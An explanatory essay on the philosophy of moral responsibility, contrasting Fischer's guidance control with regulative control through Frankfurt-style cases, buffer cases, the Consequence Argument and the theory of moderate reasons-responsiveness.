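# Guidance Control and Regulative Control: Responsible Agency When an Override Exists but Is Not Used

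## What is the difference between guiding an action and being able to do otherwise?

Philosophers distinguish guidance control from regulative control in debates about free will and moral responsibility. The terms come from John Martin Fischer, who set them out in his 1994 book *The Metaphysics of Free Will* and developed them with Mark Ravizza in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). A person has guidance control of an action when it comes from their own process of deciding and that process responds to reasons. A person has regulative control when they can either perform the action or refrain from it. Fischer and Ravizza argue that a person can have guidance control without regulative control, though people ordinarily assume that the two go together. They also argue that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. If they are right, someone can deserve blame or praise for an unavoidable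 act.

"Responsible" has more than one meaning. Van Inwagen's *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025) contrasts a father who is responsible for his daughter's education, because providing it is his duty, with a father who is responsible for her poor education, because it is his fault. The free-will debate is about fault, and about credit when things go well. Many of its participants explain this sense of responsibility through P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", which drew attention to the "reactive attitudes", the feelings with which people respond to others' good or ill will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), a wrong typically provokes resentment in the victim, indignation in a bystander and guilt in a wrongdoer who comes to see what they did. Fischer's *Responsibility and Self-Expression* (1999) defines being morally responsible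 for something as being an apt target of such attitudes on the basis of it.

Some philosophers prefer to say that a responsible person is one whom others can fairly ask for an explanation, or one whose conduct can be recorded as good or bad in a sort of moral ledger. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) takes no side among these views. His theory is about the conditions for being responsible, and he accepts the two traditional ones, that a person must know enough about what they are doing and must be in control of it. The dispute is about what counts as being in control.

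One old answer is that control means having options. The principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) applies this idea to responsibility: nobody is morally responsible for an act unless they could have done otherwise. "Could have" here means "were able to", but the phrase has other uses. Van Inwagen's example is the sentence "You could have ended my career", which can tell a friend who babbled at a press conference that he very nearly did, or tell an enemy who passed up a chance for revenge that he was able to.

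### The car and the locked room

Fischer's standard illustration is a car. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer 1997), a driver wants to turn right, signals, turns the wheel and takes the car carefully round the corner. The car works properly, and the driver could have formed the intention to go left instead, in which case the car would have gone left. This driver has both guidance control and regulative control.

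Now put the driver in a driving school's car with dual controls. The learner turns right just as before, for the same reasons and with the same movements of the wheel. But the instructor also wants the car to go right, and would have used the second set of controls to take it there at the first sign that the learner was inclined to go anywhere else. No such sign appears and the instructor does nothing. The learner steered the car, so she has guidance control of its turn. She could not have made it go anywhere else, so she lacks regulative control. (The instructor appears only in a footnote. Fischer's main version has a hidden fault in the steering, which would send the car to the right if the driver tried any other direction, and he says that the two versions have the same implications.)

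Guiding a car takes more than causing it to turn. A driver who sneezes and jerks the wheel also makes the car go right, but Fischer uses sneezes, seizures and spasms as examples of what guidance control excludes. The learner's turn expresses her intention, and she adjusts it as she goes. In the 1997 paper, Fischer admits that at this point he is relying on an intuitive idea of guiding, not a precise account. He and Ravizza later developed an account based on whether the process behind an action responds to reasons.

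Fischer also uses a preposition to distinguish guidance control from regulative control. The learner controls the car, and is in control of it, but does not have control *over* it, because "over" in his usage implies that more than one path is available. This is partly stipulation, since many English speakers would say that the learner had control over the car. The distinction is still useful, because two people who agree on every fact can otherwise give opposite answers to "Was she in control?"

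The distinction is much older than Fischer's terms. In the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke imagined a man who is asleep when others carry him into a room and lock him in with someone he has been longing to see. He wakes and gladly stays. Locke held that the man stays voluntarily but is not free to leave, because liberty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* explains, was for Locke a two-way power: the power to do a thing if one wills to do it, and the power to forbear if one wills that. The man has only the first. In Fischer's retelling, which makes the guidance easier to see, the man thinks about whether to leave, decides for his own reasons to stay, and never learns that the door is locked.

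Some commentators worry that in Locke's case the man's wish to stay cannot cause him to stay, or is at best one cause alongside the lock, because the door is locked the whole time. The car case avoids this problem. The instructor's controls move nothing during the turn, so the learner's steering fully explains why the car went right. An unused override is more like the instructor's idle controls than the lock.

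Neither example removes every alternative, as Fischer concedes. Locke's man could have decided to leave and tried the door, and the driver with the faulty steering could have decided to go left and pulled at the wheel. A defender of PAP can therefore say that they are responsible because they could at least have decided or tried otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt removed most of these remaining alternatives with an example in which the override works inside the person's head and would act before a contrary choice could form.

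### Why Fischer wanted the distinction

The pressure to separate the two kinds of control came from causal determinism, the thesis, in van Inwagen's short definition, that the past and the laws of nature determine a unique future. If it is true, what becomes of the ability to do otherwise? Carl Ginet in the 1960s, and later van Inwagen, developed an argument that it disappears. Van Inwagen named it the Consequence Argument. In outline:

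1. No one has any power over the past or over the laws of nature.
2. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail everything that happens in the future, and no one has any power over that fact either.
3. So, if determinism is true, no one has any power over what happens in the future, including their own actions.

The inference depends on the idea that powerlessness passes from facts to their consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a poker game in which Jim holds two pairs and Sam draws a straight flush. Jim has no power over Sam's draw or over the rule that a straight flush beats two pairs, so he has no power over the fact that Sam's hand beats his.

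*Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?* (2013) contains a stricter version, which replaces powerlessness with a principle about the fixity of the past and the laws: a person is able to do something only if their doing it could continue the actual past under the actual laws. Suppose that determinism is true, that the world is in state P at breakfast, that the laws are L, and that a woman signs a letter at noon. Determinism implies that any possible world in state P at breakfast and with laws L matches the actual world at every other time, so she signs in every such world. Her not signing therefore cannot continue the actual past under the actual laws, and by the principle she was not able, at any point in the morning, to refrain from signing at noon. The same reasoning applies to every act, so if it is sound and determinism is true, no one has regulative control of anything.

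Compatibilists, who think that free will can coexist with determinism, have objected to this argument in several ways. David Lewis agreed that no one can break a law of nature, but he thought a person may be able to do something such that, if they did it, the laws would have been slightly different. He thought compatibilists need only this weaker ability. Others make the same claim about the past. Michael Slote objected to the inference instead. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon is unavoidable for people alive now because it has nothing to do with their agency, and Slote thought it a mistake to apply that notion of unavoidability to a person's own choices. Another objection is that the fixity principle assumes what the argument is meant to prove. The 2013 paper defends the principle against that charge but leaves open whether the argument is sound.

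Fischer's response was to avoid the dispute. He finds the Consequence Argument persuasive, and in *Did I Cheat?*, a Philosophy Talk post that followed his appearance on the programme, he says he thinks guidance control is compatible with determinism but regulative control is not. His position, semicompatibilism, is that moral responsibility is compatible with causal determinism even if the ability to do otherwise is not. Hieronymi (2011) notes in *Making a Difference* that semicompatibilism is officially neutral about whether determinism removes regulative control, and that Fischer's own belief that it does is an addition to the theory.

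Fischer wanted our status as responsible agents to be resilient to discoveries in physics. Suppose everyone believed that the basic laws of nature carried probabilities of 99 percent, and physicists then announced that the figure was 100. Fischer thinks it would be absurd to stop holding one another responsible, and that our standing as agents should not "hang on a thread" of that sort. He thinks a good theory should secure this resilience, but says that doing so is not evidence that his theory is true. Even if we give up the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP), determinism might undermine responsibility in another way, for instance by implying that no one is the ultimate source of what they do. Fischer accepts that this concern needs a separate answer.

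Hieronymi thinks that Fischer gives away too much. When she deliberates about whether to stay in her present line of work or take up something new, what she does depends on what she decides. She argues that this is making a difference, and that no discovery in physics could show otherwise. Fischer concedes to his opponents a special power to change the future through a choice that the past and the laws of nature do not settle. Hieronymi suspects that this power is an illusion and that nothing could count as having it. She also finds it ironic that Fischer wanted to keep responsibility safe from physics but left it to physicists to say whether people make a difference.

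Van Inwagen's 2025 paper, by contrast, defends the claim that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they were able to act otherwise on some occasion. This is much weaker than PAP. A drunk driver who cannot brake in time still meets the condition if he was able to refuse the last drink.

The distinction applies to overrides even if none of this is resolved. The learner in the dual-control car lacks regulative control simply because the instructor beside her has a second set of controls and would use them if she tried to steer elsewhere. A compatibilist who thinks that determinism leaves people's options intact can still agree that this learner could not have taken the car left.

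### Ana and the standby component

In an invented example, the override is closer to the decision. Ana decides whether to approve payments in a company's accounts department. She has an implant with a standby component that monitors her reasoning but normally does not intervene. If she were about to refuse a payment, it would redirect her thinking so that she approved it. Fischer uses a similar set-up in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, where a device in a voter's brain would intervene only if he were about to choose the other party.

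Today Ana has an invoice for roof repairs. She checks it against the order and sees that the roofers finished the job. She thinks the price is a little high but decides it isn't worth an argument, and she approves the invoice. The component has monitored all of this without intervening. Without it, she would have had the same thoughts and made the same decision.

Ana seems, then, to have guided the approval, because it came from her own weighing of the order, the finished roof and the price. Yet she could not have refused. In one respect she was worse off than the driver with the faulty steering, who could at least have decided to go left, because she could not even have decided to refuse.

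Suppose it turns out that the roofers padded the bill, and that ten more minutes with the invoice would have exposed it. Ana's manager is angry and blames her. Ana can truthfully answer that she could not have refused the payment, but her manager can point out that this had nothing to do with why she approved it.

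## Can a person be responsible for an act that could not have been avoided?

The manager's answer to Ana is a short version of Harry Frankfurt's argument against PAP. When Frankfurt published *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), nearly everyone in the free-will debate accepted the principle, though compatibilists and their opponents disagreed about what "could have done otherwise" means. Frankfurt thought the principle was false, and that it looked true because people thought of the wrong examples.

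In the familiar cases of coercion, hypnotic suggestion and inner compulsion, whatever makes the person act also makes it impossible for them to do anything else. We excuse the person, and we naturally suppose that we do so because they had no alternative. Frankfurt asked whether we would still excuse someone if something closed off every alternative but played no part in producing the act.

Frankfurt developed his answer through a series of men, all called Jones. Each decides for his own reasons to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. One Jones is so stubborn that he would carry out any decision whatever the consequences. He is responsible for what he does, but he also had alternatives, because the threat would not have stopped him from doing something else. Another Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, so he is not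 responsible. The important case is a third Jones, a reasonable man who would have given in to the threat but who acts on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt thinks we should judge him just as we would if we had never heard of the threat. On this view, coercion excuses people only when it is the reason they act.

A critic can still say that the reasonable Jones was able to defy the threat and take the penalty. So Frankfurt added a fourth Jones and another man, Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it became clear that Jones was going to decide on something else, Black would make sure that Jones decided to do what Black wants, and did it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never acts.

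Frankfurt deliberately leaves open what Black would have done. It might be a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain, and anyone with a theory of "could have done otherwise" may pick whatever would remove the ability on that theory. A footnote allows readers who dislike the human manipulator to replace Black with a programmed machine, or with natural forces that involve no will at all. (Frankfurt learned after thinking up the example that Robert Nozick had used one of the same type in lectures.)

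The argument goes like this:

1. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have prevented it.
2. Black's readiness to step in played no part in what Jones did. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons.
3. If a fact does nothing to explain why a person acted, it should carry no weight when we judge whether the person is responsible.
4. So Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though he could not have done otherwise. PAP is false.

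The argument depends mostly on step 3. Frankfurt defends it by looking at how people use the excuse "I couldn't have done anything else". He thinks we often accept this excuse because we take it to explain what the person did. Someone who offers it knowing that it was not why he acted is being disingenuous.

Frankfurt proposed replacing PAP with the principle that a person is not responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise. He considered leaving out "only", but saw that if determinism is true and removes alternatives, everyone always acts because they could not do otherwise, so the principle would excuse everyone. With "only" included, someone who acted because they really wanted to can be responsible even in a deterministic world.

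### The voter and the sign

Black can tell what Jones is about to decide because, Frankfurt says, he is "an excellent judge of such things". In a footnote, Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to decide one way and never when he was about to decide the other. Later philosophers made the twitch a standard part of the story and called it the prior sign, an involuntary indication of what the agent is about to choose. They call examples on this pattern Frankfurt-style cases and the person or device on standby the counterfactual intervener.

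In Fischer's voting case with a brain device, Jones is in the booth, still undecided between Gore and Bush. Black, a neurosurgeon who supports the Democrats, has implanted the device without Jones's knowledge.

- **t1:** a pattern of activity appears in Jones's brain. Pattern N comes before a choice of Gore, and pattern N* comes before a choice of Bush. Jones does not control which one appears.
- **t2:** Jones chooses.
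- **t3:** Jones marks his ballot.

If N* appeared at t1, the device would stimulate Jones's brain so that he chose Gore at t2 and voted for Gore at t3. The device therefore rules out a different choice as well as a different vote. In fact N appears, and the device only goes on monitoring. Jones thinks seriously about the election, chooses Gore and votes for him. Fischer finds nothing in this actual sequence that stops Jones from being responsible for his vote.

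A philosopher can stipulate a sign that predicts the choice perfectly for the sake of the example, even though how well real brain signals predict choices is an empirical question. Critics have still attacked the sign more than any other part of the story.

### Could Jones have shown a different sign?

Jones could not have chosen Bush, but N* could have appeared in his brain. Fischer calls this kind of alternative a "flicker of freedom", and a defender of PAP can say that Jones's responsibility rests on it. Fischer concedes that every case with a prior sign contains such a flicker, but he thinks an involuntary brain pattern, like a blush or a furrowed brow, is "too thin a reed" to support responsibility.

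Fischer's argument for this starts with a case in which Jones has no alternatives at all, not even a flicker. Defenders of PAP will say that Jones is not responsible. Fischer then adds a single path, on which N* appears involuntarily and a machine then makes Jones vote for Gore. Jones does not act freely on that path and is not responsible for anything that happens on it. Fischer calls it alchemy to suppose that adding such a path could make Jones responsible when he was not before. He compares this to the idea that we could turn someone's ignorance into knowledge by adding a scenario in which they make a mistake.

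Fischer therefore says that if responsibility depends on alternatives, they have to be "robust", which requires at least that they involve voluntary behaviour. Robert Kane, a libertarian (someone who thinks that we have free will and that determinism would rule it out), also holds that the relevant alternatives must be voluntary, even though he defends PAP.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), some defenders of PAP reply that the flicker matters because it indicates that nothing determined Jones's choice. But then responsibility depends on the absence of determinism, and the alternative is only evidence of that absence, whereas PAP requires the alternative itself. Fischer has the stronger argument about the flicker as a sign of indeterminism.

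Other philosophers found a more substantial alternative in the same cases. If N* had appeared, the device would have caused the vote for Gore, so Jones had an alternative to being the author of that vote. Michael McKenna argued in 1997 that the control people really care about is control over whether an act is their own. Michael Otsuka proposed a principle about blame alone, that a person is blameworthy for an act only if they could instead have behaved in a way for which they would have been entirely blameless.

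Keith Wyma made a similar point with a childhood memory. When he was four, his father took the training wheels off his bicycle and ran alongside with his arms around him, touching him too lightly to hold him up but ready to tighten his grip if he swerved. Wyma rode straight down the street and then wondered whether he had really done it himself. As an adult, he thinks he had, because he could have wobbled enough to need steadying and did not. He generalises this into the "Principle of Possibly Passing the Buck", according to which a person is responsible for something only if they could have done something else that would have left them not responsible, and did not do it.

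Fischer replies that Jones would have escaped responsibility only by accident. People ordinarily avoid blame by choosing to act well. They may not be thinking about blame at the time, but they have absorbed the standards by which others will judge them. If the device took over, Jones would not be choosing to avoid responsibility, or choosing anything that would lead to his avoiding it. Fischer thinks the bicycle ride was the boy's own because of how he pedalled and balanced, not because he might have wobbled.

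That seems right about the bicycle, since it would be odd to mention the wobble when explaining why the boy deserved credit. But a condition can be necessary for responsibility without explaining it, so McKenna and Wyma can still insist that a person who had no way out is not responsible. Fischer himself says his arguments here are not decisive. They do give Frankfurt's side the better explanation of why Jones is responsible, while the position of PAP's defenders is consistent but hard to support with these examples.

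### The dilemma

Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet developed a more damaging objection. They ask how the sign at t1 is connected with the choice at t2.

If the sign does not settle the choice, Jones can still choose Bush after N appears and the device stays idle. He is responsible for choosing Gore, but he had a robust alternative. If the sign does settle the choice, Jones cannot choose Bush once N has appeared, but then an earlier event has determined what he will do. Libertarians do not accept that people are responsible for choices determined in this way, so asserting without argument that Jones is responsible begs the question. Either way, the example does not give us an agent who is clearly responsible and clearly without alternatives.

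This dilemma succeeds against Frankfurt's original example and against the voting case as told so far. Hunt rejects PAP in *Black the Libertarian* but agrees that the original example is inadequate, because Black's judgement has to rest on some sign. The dilemma has less force for compatibilists, who can accept that Jones is responsible even if the sign determined his choice. But libertarians are PAP's most committed defenders, and Frankfurt's supporters wanted an example that would persuade them.

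One response removes the sign Black uses to predict Jones's choice. Alfred Mele and David Robb (1998) imagined that Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will cause the choice Black wants at exactly t2, unless Jones makes that choice on his own at t2. The process runs alongside Jones's own deliberation, which nothing determines, and at t2 Jones makes the choice himself.

For this to work, the process must also have disabled whatever in the brain would have produced a different decision. In David Hunt's simpler version, a freak coincidence has disabled every neural pathway except the one Jones actually uses. Jones is then like the man in Locke's locked room, except that the barrier is inside his brain.

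If only one pathway in Jones's brain is open, however, it is hard to say how this differs from the state of his brain determining his choice. Hunt is unsure whether blocking the other pathways begs the question. He also has a version in which God infallibly knew, before Jones was born, what Jones would do, but many philosophers doubt that anyone could have such knowledge, or doubt that it would remove alternatives. These cases do little to settle the dispute.

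### Buffer cases

Hunt and Derk Pereboom independently gave a better reply by changing what triggers the device. In the voting case, the device reacts to a sign of what Jones will choose. In their cases, it reacts to something that must happen before the agent could choose differently, but that would not commit the agent to choosing differently. Hunt calls this a buffer between the agent and the alternative.

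In Pereboom's example, Joe is considering claiming an illegal tax deduction. He is inclined to claim it, and could decide against it only if a moral reason struck him with a certain force. Such a reason could strike him at any moment, though he might still cheat if it did. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make Joe choose to cheat if it detected a moral reason of that force. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats without the device intervening.

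In Hunt's example, *Revenge*, Smith humiliates Jones with a practical joke, and it occurs to Jones that he would like to kill Smith. Jones goes for a walk, which gives him plenty of time to drop the idea. Given his psychology, he could decide against killing Smith only if he first considered not killing him. He could consider it, but he dwells on his grievance instead, then gets a gun, tracks Smith down and shoots him. Throughout, a device is ready to force him to decide on murder if he considers sparing Smith.

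Nothing here determines what Jones decides. The thought of sparing Smith could occur to him at any point on the walk, so a libertarian has no obvious reason to deny that Jones is responsible. Yet he cannot decide to spare Smith, because he would first have to think of doing so, and that thought would trigger the device. The buffer therefore avoids the dilemma as Widerker, Kane and Ginet stated it.

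PAP's defenders have looked for an alternative on the near side of the buffer, and they point out that Jones could have considered not killing Smith. Hunt answers that merely considering this would not have made Jones any less to blame. He contrasts Jones with a smoker, Jack, who could give up only by joining a twelve-step programme. If Jack joined, his friend Mack would slip him a pill to make his craving irresistible. Joining in order to quit would still be to Jack's credit, so PAP's defenders can reasonably say that this option matters. Jones, however, cannot plan to consider sparing Smith as a way of sparing him, because he would already need to have the thought in order to form the plan. Hunt accepts that we may well blame Jones for never having considered sparing Smith, and that Jones could have avoided this failure, but says that being responsible for it is different from being responsible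 for the killing.

A more promising suggestion is that Jones might suddenly have been horrified at himself as he approached Smith with the gun drawn. Horror is at least a move in the right direction. But Hunt says that people can feel horrified and carry on, so the feeling alone would not have let Jones avoid blame.

Philosophers still disagree about how robust a small alternative must be to matter for responsibility. According to *On Robust Alternate Possibilities and the Tax Evasion Case*, Pereboom requires that the agent could have acted in a way that she knew would keep her from being responsible. Joe has no such alternative, since he has no idea that a burst of conscience would hand his decision over to a machine. The article rejects this requirement. *Blameworthiness and Buffered Alternatives* also argues that the agents in buffer cases did have a relevant alternative, which helps explain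 why they are to blame. Pereboom has revised his account of robustness and refined the tax case in response to critics.

The critics have a point about Joe in particular. It is natural to think that he ought to have given the moral reasons more thought, and if he was able to, he had more than a flicker of freedom. Even without knowing about the device, he could know that he was not thinking very hard about whether he was doing wrong. Hunt's Jones is a cleaner example, because it is difficult to set out to have a thought.

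In the latest challenge, *A Dilemma for Buffered Alternatives*, Paskell (2025) accepts that a buffer may remove some alternatives but argues that it then shifts responsibility back to earlier provisional or character-forming decisions, which the agent could have made differently. Philosophers often trace responsibility back this way, as with the drunk driver who could have refused the last drink. PAP's defenders usually add a clause about earlier choices to the principle.

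Hunt had already considered the part of this objection about character. He asks us to compare Jones with a man whose past choices have made him unable to resist killing anyone who humiliates him. It makes sense to look to that man's past, because his character removed his alternatives. Jones's character left him free to spare Smith, and only the device made that impossible. So Jones's earlier choices do not explain why he could not have done otherwise, and until he acts, it is open whether he is the kind of person who would kill over a joke.

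Hunt also suggests placing a device behind every earlier choice. Because the thought of doing otherwise triggers each device, a Jones whose devices had never gone off would never have considered an alternative to anything he did. Hunt admits that this Jones seems too weird for us to be confident that he is a moral agent. He tries to reduce this worry by arguing that a mother who dies saving her baby from a fire deserves praise even if she never thought of doing anything else, and that people can prepare for hard choices by imagining them or listening to sermons. He also points out that with a trigger like Pereboom's, which waits for a sufficiently strong reason, Jones could consider both options without setting anything off.

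These answers work fairly well against the appeal to character but less well against provisional decisions. One could easily describe Jones as having more or less settled on murder at some point during his walk, and Hunt would then have to move the device back to that point and restart the argument. Buffer cases give Frankfurt's supporters the stronger position on the original dilemma, but it remains unsettled whether the agent passed up a relevant alternative a little earlier.

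### Fischer's answer when the sign settles the choice

Fischer is hopeful about buffer cases, but he also has a reply for the deterministic version of the story. In *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Fischer (2012) agrees that it would beg the question to assume determinism and then declare Jones responsible. He therefore argues in two steps. He first concludes only that if Jones is not responsible, that is not because he lacked the freedom to do otherwise. He then argues that being determined does not threaten responsibility in some other way.

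In this version of the case, Jones signals his choice with his eyebrows. If he raises his left eyebrow at t1, he will choose the Democrat at t2, and if he raises his right, he will choose the Republican. Determinism is true in the story, but Fischer makes no assumption about whether determinism removes alternatives. Black sees Jones raise his left eyebrow, knows what choice must follow and does not intervene. If Jones had raised his right eyebrow, Black's device would have made him choose the Democrat anyway. Fischer claims that these facts together make it impossible for Jones to choose the Republican at t2. He then says that Black and his device are plainly irrelevant to whether Jones is responsible, and concludes that the lack of alternatives is irrelevant too.

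The first step does not establish compatibilism, a point Fischer had been making for thirty years. In his 1982 article *Responsibility and Control*, he argued that an incompatibilist can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require control (later called regulative control) and still think that determinism rules out responsibility.

Widerker and Goetz (2012), in *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense*, argue that even the conditional conclusion does not follow. Once the left eyebrow has gone up, the device does not stop Jones from beginning to choose the Republican, since it reacts only to the right eyebrow. The deterministic link implies that Jones *will not* begin to choose the Republican. To conclude that he *cannot*, Fischer has to add the premises of the Consequence Argument, which imply that determinism removes alternatives, and he promised not to assume that. Black's certainty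 makes no difference, because knowing that someone will do a thing does not make it unavoidable.

They also object to the inference from "Black is irrelevant" to "the lack of alternatives is irrelevant". A fact can be irrelevant to something even when another fact that it entails is relevant. For example, if your neighbour knows that you have an elderly mother, it follows that you have one. Your neighbour's knowledge is irrelevant to whether you ought to look after her, but the fact that you have an elderly mother is relevant.

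Fischer's talk of *beginning* to choose causes him a further problem. He wanted a deterministic case to rule out this possibility because he thought that buffer cases might leave it open and that it was robust. Widerker and Goetz reply that beginning to choose is too brief to be something a person does. Nobody would know how to obey the instruction "start deciding to do this, and then immediately stop". If they are right, Fischer loses his reason for preferring the deterministic case. And if buffer cases succeed, they refute PAP without a deterministic case. PAP's defenders have the stronger argument here, and someone on Frankfurt's side would do better to rely on buffer cases.

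### What should Jones have done instead?

Widerker has another argument that does not depend on finding a fault in the examples. He argues that if we blame someone for an act, we must think it was reasonable to expect them not to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Trent, who coughs loudly during Maggie's lecture because an insect has flown into his mouth. When Maggie is annoyed, he can ask what she would have had him do. She has no good answer, so she should not blame him. Widerker thinks that an agent in a Frankfurt-style case can ask the same question.

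Frankfurt's supporters can point out that the insect not only made Trent's cough unavoidable but also explains it, because it made him cough. Suppose instead that Trent coughed to annoy Maggie, and that an insect was about to fly into his mouth and would have made him cough anyway. Maggie would then have good reason to be annoyed. But she would have had him refrain from coughing *on purpose*, which he could have done. This reply to Widerker therefore still leaves Trent the alternative that McKenna and Otsuka described.

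The same thing happens with *Revenge*. The most natural answer to Jones's question is that he should have considered sparing Smith. He was able to, and if he had, the murder would have been the device's doing and not his. Hunt can insist that this is not why we blame Jones for the killing. Still, Widerker has given a positive reason to connect blame with alternatives, which strengthens the case for PAP about blame. His argument doesn't extend to praise, because no one asks what the mother in the burning building should have done instead.

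### Does Black have to be a person?

In *A Fundamental Failure of Frankfurt's Agentic Counterfactual Intervention*, de la Torre Dwyer focuses on Black rather than Jones. He models the classical examples with finite-state machines, simple systems with a fixed set of states and a rule that determines what comes next from the current state and input. He argues that the examples work only if Black is such a system, with no agency of his own. Yet the examples are supposed to persuade people who think that responsible agents have real alternatives, and on that view a real agent in Black's position might not step in when the moment came. De la Torre Dwyer argues that if Black does have agency, alternatives return to the actual sequence as well.

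This objection is fair when Black is a human who has to make a decision on the day, so it helps PAP's defenders against the story as Frankfurt first told it. It barely weakens the versions that use a device, because those versions don't require the device to have agency. Frankfurt allowed from the start that a machine could take Black's place, and in Fischer's voting case Black has done his part before Jones enters the booth, leaving the rest to an implanted computer.

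### How strong does the case against PAP have to be?

Fischer reports that by 2012 some journals had decided to stop publishing articles on Frankfurt-style cases. In the same paper, he answers a more general doubt, which he credits largely to conversations with Patrick Todd, about whether a sensible person would give up PAP on the evidence against it. On this view, PAP is plausible and built into common sense and the criminal law, while the arguments against it are complicated and even their supporters admit that they are close calls.

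Fischer answers that his argument does not depend only on a verdict about one strange example, because the verdicts fit the general idea that responsibility depends on what actually led to the act. He also explains why PAP seems so obvious. Guidance control and regulative control nearly always occur together, so people easily mistake one for the other or assume that they must always occur together. This explanation is reasonable, but PAP's defenders can use a similar one against him. Perhaps people call Jones responsible because they are picturing an ordinary voter and have forgotten the device.

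According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers accept a weaker position. They either drop PAP and keep a principle restricted to ordinary circumstances, or say that Jones keeps a general ability to choose otherwise, which the device does not affect. The restricted principle may be all we ever need to judge people in court or in everyday life. But if Frankfurt-style cases are coherent and Jones is responsible in them, then alternatives usually accompany responsibility without being part of what it is. Hunt compares them to the spots that come with measles. He ends by asking what the underlying condition is in the case of responsibility, which he calls a very good question but does not answer.

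## What makes an action guided by the person?

Fischer and Ravizza answer Hunt's question with their theory of guidance control. As Todd and Tognazzini (2008) put it in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, an agent has guidance control of an action if and only if it comes from "the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers regard this theory as the gold standard for contemporary compatibilism. It has also attracted many objections, and Fischer has answered some of them by offering to change it.

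### Why test the process and not the person?

Theories of this kind start from the idea that people who act freely would act differently if they had a good enough reason. The natural test is whether the person responds to reasons. In the Encyclopedia's example, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo but would gladly put it down if Jimi Hendrix walked into the studio and asked him to play the electric guitar, so Zappa responds to reasons.

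Now suppose there is a counterfactual intervener, a benevolent demon named Jerry Garcia, who wants to hear the banjo and will manipulate Zappa if he shows any sign of stopping. Zappa will go on playing however nicely Hendrix asks him to stop. By the natural test, Zappa no longer responds to reasons, even though Garcia has done nothing and Zappa is playing exactly as he did before. Anyone who agrees with Frankfurt has to reject that result, because it would mean that Garcia could take away Zappa's responsibility merely by standing ready to intervene.

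Fischer's solution was to test only what actually produced the playing. This actual sequence includes Zappa's ordinary way of deciding what he would like to play, but not Garcia's manipulation. Fischer and Ravizza call the process that leads to an action, whatever it turns out to be, a mechanism. To find out whether it responds to reasons, we imagine it running undisturbed while the reasons change. If Hendrix asked and Zappa's own deliberation ran its course, Zappa would pick up the guitar. The mechanism is therefore responsive, although Zappa could not have stopped playing the banjo with Garcia in the room.

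Taking Garcia out of the story in this way is legitimate, though it can look like cheating, because we imagine these scenarios only to find out what the actual process is like. An engineer similarly learns how strong a bridge is by working out what it would do under loads it never carries. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, says that facts about other possible worlds matter to his account only because they help specify dispositions of the actual sequence. He does not treat those worlds as ones the person could have reached, so someone can have a responsive mechanism without regulative control.

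The same test applies to Ana's approval of the roofers' invoice. If the roofers had never finished the job and Ana had completed her own deliberation, she would have noticed and refused to pay. The standby component could have made her approve the invoice only by replacing that deliberation. So the process that actually ran was responsive to facts about the roof, and Ana had guidance control of the approval if the process was also her own.

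### How responsive does it have to be?

Fischer and Ravizza's strictest standard is strong reasons-responsiveness. A mechanism meets this standard if an agent acting on it when there was sufficient reason to do otherwise would recognise that reason, choose to do otherwise and do so. A sufficient reason is one good enough to justify acting differently.

Strong responsiveness is too strict a requirement for responsibility. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper that tests the theory against research on autism, gives the example of a weak-willed shoplifter. His desire for an item in a shop is not overwhelming, and he knows that stealing is wrong, but he takes it anyway. He had sufficient reason not to steal and did not act on it, so his mechanism is not strongly responsive. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, he would not be responsible for the theft. Nor would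 anyone else be responsible for doing what they had sufficient reason not to do, so there would be very little to blame people for.

Weak reasons-responsiveness is much easier to meet. It requires only that in at least one possible scenario, the same mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises this reason and does otherwise. Fischer used this standard in his 1994 book but, as McKenna notes, he called it a first approximation.

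Weak responsiveness is too low a standard. A shoplifter might put the goods back only if a sulky teenager in the café next door were reading Charles Bukowski's novel *Ham on Rye*, which he would see as a reason not to steal. His mechanism is weakly responsive, but he hardly seems to be in control of himself. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns. Adding more strange reasons doesn't solve the problem. McKenna imagines a woman, Edwina, who would refuse to help a man called Edward only if he was wearing a Yankees hat, had just been singing a Beatles song or smelled of garlic.

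Fischer and Ravizza settled on moderate reasons-responsiveness, a standard that divides responsiveness into two capacities. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to turn those reasons into choices and then actions. The weak-willed shoplifter recognises the reason not to steal but fails to react to it, whereas something is wrong with how the Bukowski shoplifter recognises reasons. In their chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) therefore argue that responsibility sets a stricter requirement for receptivity than for reactivity.

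A moderately responsive mechanism must be *regularly receptive*. In some possible scenarios where the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent must recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and these scenarios must form an understandable pattern. Todd and Tognazzini illustrate this with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. She would recognise a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. But if she would not recognise a price of $6 million as a sufficient reason too, and could not explain the difference in a way that made sense, we should doubt that she is responsible for buying the ticket.

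Fischer and Ravizza test the pattern with an imaginary interview, in which a third party asks the agent about actual and hypothetical situations. The interviewer takes the agent's own values and beliefs into account, so someone with unusual values or beliefs can pass. The answers must still be minimally grounded in reality, and the agent must recognise some moral reasons as well as practical ones.

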